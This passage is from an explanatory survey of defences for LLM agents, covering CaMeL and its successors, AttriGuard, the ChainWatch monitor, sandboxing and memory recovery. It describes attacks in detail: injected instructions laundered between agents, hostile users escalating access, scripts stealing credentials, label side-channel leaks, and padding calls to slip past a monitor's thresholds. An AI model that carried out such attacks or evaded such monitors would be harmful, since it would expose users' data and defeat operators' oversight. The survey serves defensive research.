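The barrier would stop working if a developer later gave the assistant a reporting tool with access to the whole database, because that tool would be a new route to the data. It also can't prevent harm from permitted actions, such as working out a rival's sales from two group totals that the company lets any customer see.

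## Defences that cover the whole path

A defence can cover the whole chain by carrying information, such as who is asking or which text led to a call, from an early boundary to a later one. It can also limit the final effect regardless of how an attacker steered the agent. Chen and colleagues compare an agent to a partly trusted human delegate, whose authority an organisation limits in advance because it expects things to go wrong sometimes.

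### Tools that act with the user's permissions

In a confused-deputy attack, the agent uses a permission that the user lacks. The most direct remedy is to let a tool do only what both the user and the agent may do. In the notation introduced earlier, a call that exercises right *r* on object *o* goes through only if

(*o*, *r*) ∈ Priv(*U*) ∩ Priv(*D*).

A confused deputy needs a right that is missing from Priv(*U*), so this rule excludes it by definition. In the sales assistant it would work like this:

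1. The customer logs in, and the login service issues a token that names the shop and expires after a few minutes.
2. The software around the model keeps the token. The model never sees it and can't supply a different one.
3. When the model calls the query tool, the software attaches the token.
4. The database checks the token and returns only that shop's rows.

Suppose the customer now controls the model completely. However often the model requests every shop's rows, the database still returns just one shop's, so the customer sees only what an ordinary sales page would have shown them.

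This protection works only if the login identifies the right person, which can fail, as OpenClaw's forged senders show. Every route to the data must also use the token. A Python tool that can find the company's own database password can bypass it.

Some legitimate requests need more access than the customer has, such as a comparison with the average for a product category. The company can give that access to a small separate service that accepts a category and returns one number. This service is still a deputy, but it is much harder to confuse because it takes no free text. Refunds also need a service with its own authority, since customers can't pay themselves, and that service should check the order records before issuing a refund.

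For a coding agent on a developer's computer, the user's permissions are too broad. In Chen and colleagues' opening example, the agent could read cloud credentials it didn't need for its task because the developer could read them. A narrower rule would also limit the agent to the permissions its task needs. If the software infers those permissions from the user's request, a hostile user can influence them, but still can't exceed Priv(*U*) because both limits apply.

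### Separating the plan from the data

User-scoped authority does little for an innocent user whose agent reads a hostile document, because the attacker then wants to exploit the user's own permissions. Researchers at Google DeepMind designed CaMeL for this situation and presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on a pattern by the developer Simon Willison that divides the work between two language models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, illustrate it with an agent that looks up Bob's email address in a channel's messages and tells him when a meeting starts:

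1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program reads the channel, extracts the address and sends the message.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores the channel's messages in a variable that the privileged model never reads.
3. A quarantined model reads the messages and returns an address. It has no tools, so instructions hidden in the messages can't make it act.
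4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the labels on the arguments and allows or refuses the call.

A hostile message can't add a call to the program, because the program exists before either model reads the message. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent stays within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Outside data can still determine which of the plan's existing branches the agent takes.

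Outside data can also change the values that the program uses. A hostile message could give the attacker's address as Bob's, and the program would send Bob's message there. To prevent this, a policy can use the labels to refuse any recipient whose address came from untrusted text. But that policy also blocks the task when the channel contains Bob's real address.

Such refusals are one reason CaMeL makes agents less useful. Another is that the privileged model has to plan without seeing any data, which requires knowing in advance what each tool's output will look like. In tests that He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *AttriGuard*, CaMeL stopped all four kinds of fixed attack. However, an agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 38.0% of ordinary tasks with CaMeL and 57.6% without it, and the average time per task under attack rose from 11.5 to 165.5 seconds. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026)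 report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on the policy checks halves CaMeL's usefulness on a set of banking tasks. Both teams propose alternatives to CaMeL, so they have some interest in showing its weaknesses. Both also used the AgentDojo benchmark, which includes the banking tasks, so their results aren't fully independent.

### CaMeL's successors

CaMeL protects a single agent, while companies increasingly use an orchestrator that delegates parts of a task to specialised agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built such a system from three agents and gave each its own CaMeL protection. They asked the system to send Julie a Slack message summarising job applicants, and planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address.

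The database agent and the orchestrator both treated the planted text as data. But the orchestrator's request to a notification agent included the summary, which still contained the planted instruction. That agent treated the whole request as its user's instruction, so its privileged model wrote a plan that also emailed the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted text becomes trusted by passing from one agent to the next.

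Their successor, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into a message and a set of variables. The receiving agent's privileged model reads only the message. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output, so the sending agent has to pass the applicant summary as a variable, with its labels attached.

The multi-CaMeL evaluation covered five models, with 949 attack scenarios for each. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence, so the scenarios were too easy to show much about the newest models. The design itself is stronger evidence, because an attacker still can't get an injection into the message by rewording it.

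On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the share that agents completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered completion by another 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 for those two. More capable models therefore seem to cope better with planning without seeing the data. But Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all these tests without policy checks, which caused most of the loss in the banking test. A company that needs the checks could therefore see a considerably larger drop.

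The guarantee also depends on the interpreter tracking labels correctly, and Garby and colleagues describe two ways CaMeL's interpreter fails to. In the first, a program marks a customer as rich, then removes the mark in a branch that runs only when the balance is low. If the balance is high, the interpreter skips the branch and never labels the mark as secret. A later email that depends on the mark is then allowed, which reveals that the balance is high. The second leak is in the ordinary Python loop that reruns a plan after a failure. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so an attacker who causes many reruns can learn that secret one bit at a time.

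Their alternative is a small programming language called LLMbda. They gave a computer-checked proof that labels spread correctly through every program in it, including programs that a model writes during a run. The property is a form of noninterference, which roughly means that changing a secret can't change how likely the program is to produce any given public result, leaving aside whether the program finishes. On the banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs and was about as useful as CaMeL without policy checks. The proof covers only how labels spread, so a developer still has to choose policies that forbid the right things.

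### What these designs assume about the user

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted and focuses on hostile outside content, a focus that multi-CaMeL and LLMbda share. Trusting the request makes sense for a personal assistant. It also suits a marketplace employee's agent, because CaMeL keeps instructions hidden in a product name from reaching the model that writes the plan.

In a sequential escalation, however, the request itself is the attack. Suppose the customer who poses as an analyst asks a CaMeL version of the sales assistant to compare every shop. The privileged model reads the false claim as trusted text and writes a program that queries all the shops and draws a chart, and the interpreter runs it as written. Control-flow integrity still holds, because the plan depends only on the user's instruction.

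Some of CaMeL's usual policies also fail to stop attacks that start in the user's input. One example policy lets an agent change a password only if the new password came from the user. This stops a web page from supplying the password, but it treats everything the user types as trustworthy. The same problem arises when an innocent user pastes in a supplier's email, because the privileged model also reads any instructions in the pasted text.

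The labels could still protect the rival shops if the database marked each row as readable only by the shop it belongs to and a policy refused to show it to anyone else. CaMeL would then be enforcing user-scoped authority. The protection would come from the login that the labels rely on, and separating plan from data would add nothing against this customer.

### Rules for calls and plans

Rule-based mediation puts software between the model and its tools. The software checks each proposed call against rules that the operator wrote and the model can't change. Progent, described earlier, works this way and sharply reduced the success of fixed attacks, though only in a test with an honest user.

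A rule about a single tool call can't express a requirement about order, such as getting approval before shutting something down. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT extends CaMeL with rules about order. CaMeL's privileged model writes a complete program in advance, so CaMeLoT can check every path through it before any tool runs. It turns the program into a finite set of states, one for each step, and marks which tools each step calls and where their arguments came from. Software called a model checker then searches all the paths for one that breaks a rule.

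For an agent that handles security alerts, one rule looks like this, slightly simplified:

**AG**(isolate_host ⇒ approval_requested).

**AG** means "at every step on every path". The rule forbids any plan that could disconnect a computer without first requesting approval. If the checker finds a path that breaks the rule, it returns that path to the privileged model, which tries to repair the plan.

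In part of this test, users made requests they shouldn't have. In one, the user reports a colleague's suspicion about a computer, says time is short, and tells the agent to skip the approval and isolate the machine. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote unsafe plans for four such requests. CaMeLoT caught all four, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught none. This isn't a fair comparison, because Nikolaou and colleagues deliberately chose rules that CaMeL can't naturally express, and four plans is a very small sample. But the result does illustrate why the rules must come from the operator, since the user's wording influenced the plan but not the rule.

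The example rule checks only that the plan requests approval, so the approval tool itself must stop the plan if the answer is no. A hostile user could also spread an attack over several requests, each with its own plan, so the rules would have to take earlier plans into account.

Strict rules also block legitimate tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL and CaMeLoT on 97 ordinary tasks with no attacks, again with Haiku 4.5. Both systems completed the same 42 tasks, blocked another 17, and allowed plans that didn't do what the user wanted on 22 more. Their results differed on the remaining 16. When CaMeLoT blocks a plan, it does so before the agent has spent time on tool calls or changed anything. But six of the 28 CaMeL policies the researchers tried to reproduce depend on facts that are available only during the run, such as who can currently read a shared file.

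An agent that doesn't write its plan in advance needs a check on every action. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes software for running agents on a user's own computer, in which the model only proposes actions. The host application decides whether to allow each one according to a permission mode, asks for confirmation where needed, and records the decision in a replayable trace. Local tools, plug-ins and outside servers all go through the same check, so an attacker can't avoid the rules by choosing a different kind of tool. The paper contributes this architecture and claims no formal safety guarantee for it.

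### Isolated execution

Rules on tool calls work poorly when an argument is itself a program, such as the sales assistant's chart script. The company can instead run each script in a separate process with only the resources a chart needs. The software puts the customer's sales figures into an empty folder, runs the script there without a network connection, copies out one image and deletes the folder. Limits on time, memory and storage contain a runaway script.

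Some tasks need a database connection during the run. For those, the process should receive the customer's short-lived token and never the company's password. A script that steals the token gets a few minutes of access to data the customer could already see. By contrast, OpenClaw's stolen gateway token let an attacker rewrite the list of approved programs.

Isolation breaks the chain at the boundary between agent and execution, regardless of why the model wrote the script, so it works equally well against a hostile user, a hostile document and an honest mistake. The 2023 attacks by Liu and colleagues support this, since only two applications resisted because of a deliberate restriction, and both kept the generated code off the server. But isolation assumes that the agent can't edit the sandbox's settings, an assumption that failed in OpenClaw and AutoGPT.

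### Tracing a call to its cause

A gate could make better decisions if it knew what led to a call. AttriGuard tries to find out by experiment. He and colleagues start from an ideal measure, which they call the control effect of outside text on a call *c*:

CE(*c*) = log *p*(*c*) − log *p*₀(*c*).

Here *p*(*c*) is the probability that the agent makes the call after reading the text, and *p*₀(*c*) is the probability if the text could supply facts but couldn't steer the agent. A large difference means that the text caused the call. Commercial models don't usually reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard runs the agent a second time and checks whether the call appears again:

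1. The agent reads the original text and proposes a call.
2. Another model rewrites the text to weaken its influence. It turns structured data into plain sentences, and changes "You should send the report" into a statement that the text says the report should be sent. A stronger setting also removes reasons that make an action seem necessary.
3. AttriGuard gives the agent the same request and the same past actions, but with the rewritten text.
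4. If the agent proposes the same call, the software executes the original one. If only the arguments differ, a model judges whether the call still fits the user's task. If the agent doesn't use that tool at all, AttriGuard blocks the call.

The agent works from the original text and uses the rewritten text only for checking, because rewriting can lose details. When He and colleagues made an agent work from the rewritten text alone, it completed 61.8% of ordinary tasks, down from 70.6%.

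AttriGuard stopped all the fixed attacks in the main comparison. It made the agent take about three times as long as an undefended one, a much smaller slowdown than CaMeL's. In a further test by He and colleagues, attackers knew how AttriGuard worked and had 200 attempts at each of 61 scenarios. They succeeded in 6.6% of scenarios on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.8% on Llama 3.3 70B. On Gemini, the same kind of attacker succeeded in 82.0% of scenarios against MELON, which also reruns the agent. Raising the limit to 500 attempts didn't help attackers against AttriGuard. However, AttriGuard offers no proof of security, and 61 scenarios are a small sample.

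With AttriGuard, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 59.8% to 54.3% on Llama and rose from 57.6% to 67.4% on Gemini. The rise on Gemini is nine tasks out of 92 and probably reflects variation between runs. Llama did worst on travel tasks, where it completed roughly 20% fewer. These tasks can require up to 18 tool calls, and He and colleagues think the model's choices varied so much between the two runs AttriGuard compares that the defence mistook legitimate calls for attacks.

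AttriGuard does not protect against attacks when the user lets outside content decide what the agent should do, as in "Complete the to-do list in this file". Its evaluation excluded such cases, removing 62 of 944 attack scenarios for this and similar reasons. Adaptive attackers were also most successful against PIGuard on requests like these.

AttriGuard also doesn't protect against a hostile user, because its threat model assumes that the attacker can't change the user's message. If a customer asks for every shop's sales, the second run contains the same request, and the agent will probably propose the same query. AttriGuard would correctly attribute the query to the user and let it through. The database would have to check whether this user is entitled to the data.

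### Watching the sequence of calls

Most calls in STAC's chains look harmless, so a monitor might do better by judging the whole session. In *ChainWatch*, Narayan, Jyoti and Singh (2026) propose such a monitor for agents that use MCP. It would sit between the agent and its tool servers and see every call and response. They published it in July 2026 as a design specification and have not tested it on real sessions.

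ChainWatch would turn each call into 20 numbers:

| What the numbers describe | How many | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of tool | 5 | Read, write, execute, network, configure |
| Sensitivity of the arguments | 1 | Credentials score higher than file paths |
| Movement of data | 4 | Whether the call uses an earlier call's output |
| Timing | 3 | Interval since the last call |
| Output | 7 | Instruction-like text, a changed tool definition |

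A hidden Markov model would then assign each call to a stage of an attack. Such a model infers a sequence of states that nobody can observe from evidence that somebody can. The hidden states here are reconnaissance, trust building, injection, escalation, lateral movement and exfiltration. For calls with features *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ, a hidden Markov model scores a possible sequence of stages *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ by

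π(*s*₁) *B*(*v*₁ | *s*₁) × ∏ *A*(*s*ₜ | *s*ₜ₋₁) *B*(*v*ₜ | *s*ₜ), with *t* running from 2 to *n*.

π is the probability of starting in a given stage, *A* the probability of moving from one stage to another, and *B* the probability of seeing certain features in a stage. Narayan and colleagues specify that small steps forward should be likely and large jumps unlikely, but the actual values can't be estimated until there is labelled data.

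Finally, five rules would examine the last ten calls. They look for:

- reconnaissance followed directly by access to sensitive data;
- sensitive data moving while the agent uses two or more servers;
- a read followed within five calls by a network call that carries the data;
- a jump of two or more stages;
- a change to a configuration at a late stage.

The read-then-send and configuration rules would block the pending call, and the other three would warn a person.

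Narayan and colleagues trace five published or illustrative attacks through ChainWatch's design by hand, using feature values they assigned themselves. In one, a banking agent checks a balance, lists payees, adds a new payee and transfers money. ChainWatch would warn at the third call and block the fourth. But an honest customer paying a new plumber could make the same four calls. The model also has no state for ordinary work, so it would have to assign even an honest session to stages of an attack.

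The scenarios are also slightly inconsistent. In an attack on a WhatsApp server, only the stage-jump rule fires, which should produce a warning, but the text reports a critical alert. A working implementation would have exposed such mistakes.

False alarms will largely determine whether a monitor like this is usable. Narayan and colleagues give no figures for them because, they explain, existing benchmarks lack the labelled sessions needed to measure them. Suppose the sales assistant has 10,000 conversations a day, of which ten are attacks, and a monitor catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would produce nine correct alerts and about 100 false ones. Employees would soon ignore warnings that are wrong more than nine times out of ten, and an automatic block would interrupt about 100 honest customers every day.

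ChainWatch considers an attacker who issues a series of permitted requests, which CaMeL and AttriGuard don't. However, it assumes the attacker doesn't know its thresholds. An attacker who knew them could put ten harmless calls between the steps that matter. ChainWatch would also treat a Python script as a single call, whatever the script does when it runs.

### Repairing memory and stored state

Some attacks will get through, and blocking the next call doesn't repair what an earlier one changed. Jing and colleagues argue that recovery should be a core requirement once an attack reaches an agent's memory or the state shared by several agents. They count recovery among the less developed areas of research. Chen and colleagues found similar gaps in the papers they reviewed, particularly in protecting stored memory and withdrawing permissions an agent already has.

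Suppose the customer's script ran on the company's server, changed the assistant's program and planted a note in its shared memory. Deleting the conversation would fix neither. The company would have to:

1. suspend the customer's account, cancel active tokens and stop any running scripts;
2. replace the database password and every other secret that the script could have read;
3. reinstall the assistant's program from a copy that the server can't modify;
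4. delete the planted note and everything that the agent derived from it.

The order matters, because an attacker who still has the old password could undo the repairs. Deleting derived notes is the hardest step. If the agent summarised the planted note and later used the summary to write another note, the false claim exists in three places. Finding every copy requires following the records forwards from the planted note, using the same records that investigators use to trace the attack back to its source. This works only if each summary keeps a record of what went into it, and Jing and colleagues want future benchmarks to test whether such records survive summarisation.

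Even with complete records, the company may have to delete too much. If the agent read the planted note at the start of every conversation, everything it wrote afterwards could depend on that note. Restoring the memory from a backup made before the attack is simpler, but it also loses the legitimate notes customers have added since.

Other effects can't be reversed. The company can't make a customer forget a rival's sales figures, and it may not be able to recover a payment. This is the best reason to check high-impact actions before they happen. Jing and colleagues also recommend making actions reversible where possible. For example, the assistant could hold a change to its shared notes for a day before using it in other customers' conversations.

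### The sales assistant with its defences in place

None of these defences stops the customer from persuading the model that they are an analyst. Training models to rank instructions makes that less likely, but the company should plan for it to happen. The table shows what each defence would do if the model then queries every shop, and if it writes a script to find the database password.

| Defence | Query for every shop | Script that finds the password | What it leaves open |
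|---|---|---|---|
| Tools act for the customer | Stops it, because the database returns one shop's rows | Stops it only if the company's password isn't on the server | Forged or stolen logins |
| CaMeL and its successors | Allow it, unless labels restrict who may read each row | Allow it as part of the customer's plan, unless a policy forbids it | Anything hostile in the user's own message |
| Rules for calls and plans | Stop it if a rule compares the requested shop with the login | Allow it if they permit the Python tool | Whatever the rules don't cover |
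| Isolated execution | Allows it | Stops it, because the script has no network, password or other files | Harm through permitted tools |
| AttriGuard | Probably allows it | Probably allows it | Anything the user asks for |
| ChainWatch | Probably sees an ordinary read | May warn someone | Slow attacks, and an unknown number of false alarms |
| Recovery | Can't take back the figures | Can repair altered files and notes | Disclosure and payments |

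CaMeL and AttriGuard do badly here because they defend against a different attack. They would be far more useful if the company let its assistant read web pages or customers' emails.

Against the hostile customer, the company can combine user-scoped authority, a rule on each call and isolated execution. To find out whether the combination has a common point of failure, it can assume that each part fails in turn and ask what still protects the rival shops:

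| What fails | What still protects the rival shops |
|---|---|
| The model follows the customer completely | The database's row limit, the rule on calls and the sandbox |
| The database's row limit | The software around the model rejects calls that name another shop, and the sandbox keeps scripts away from the database |
| The rule on calls | The database's row limit |
| The sandbox | The company's password isn't on the server, so the script is still subject to the row limit |
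| The login | None of the above |

As the last row shows, the row limit and the rule on calls both take the shop's identity from the login, so someone who logs in as a rival gets past both. The company therefore needs a separate identity check that doesn't involve the agent, such as a confirmation on the shop owner's phone when somebody logs in from a new device. Running each customer's session on its own machine would also help, because a script that escaped a shared sandbox might find the tokens of other shops that were logged in.

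With those additions, no single failure in the table gives the customer a rival's records. The customer can still work out a rival's sales by subtracting one permitted group total from another, even when every component does what the company told it to. To prevent that, the company has to change what it permits, for instance by offering totals only for fixed groups of shops that customers can't choose.
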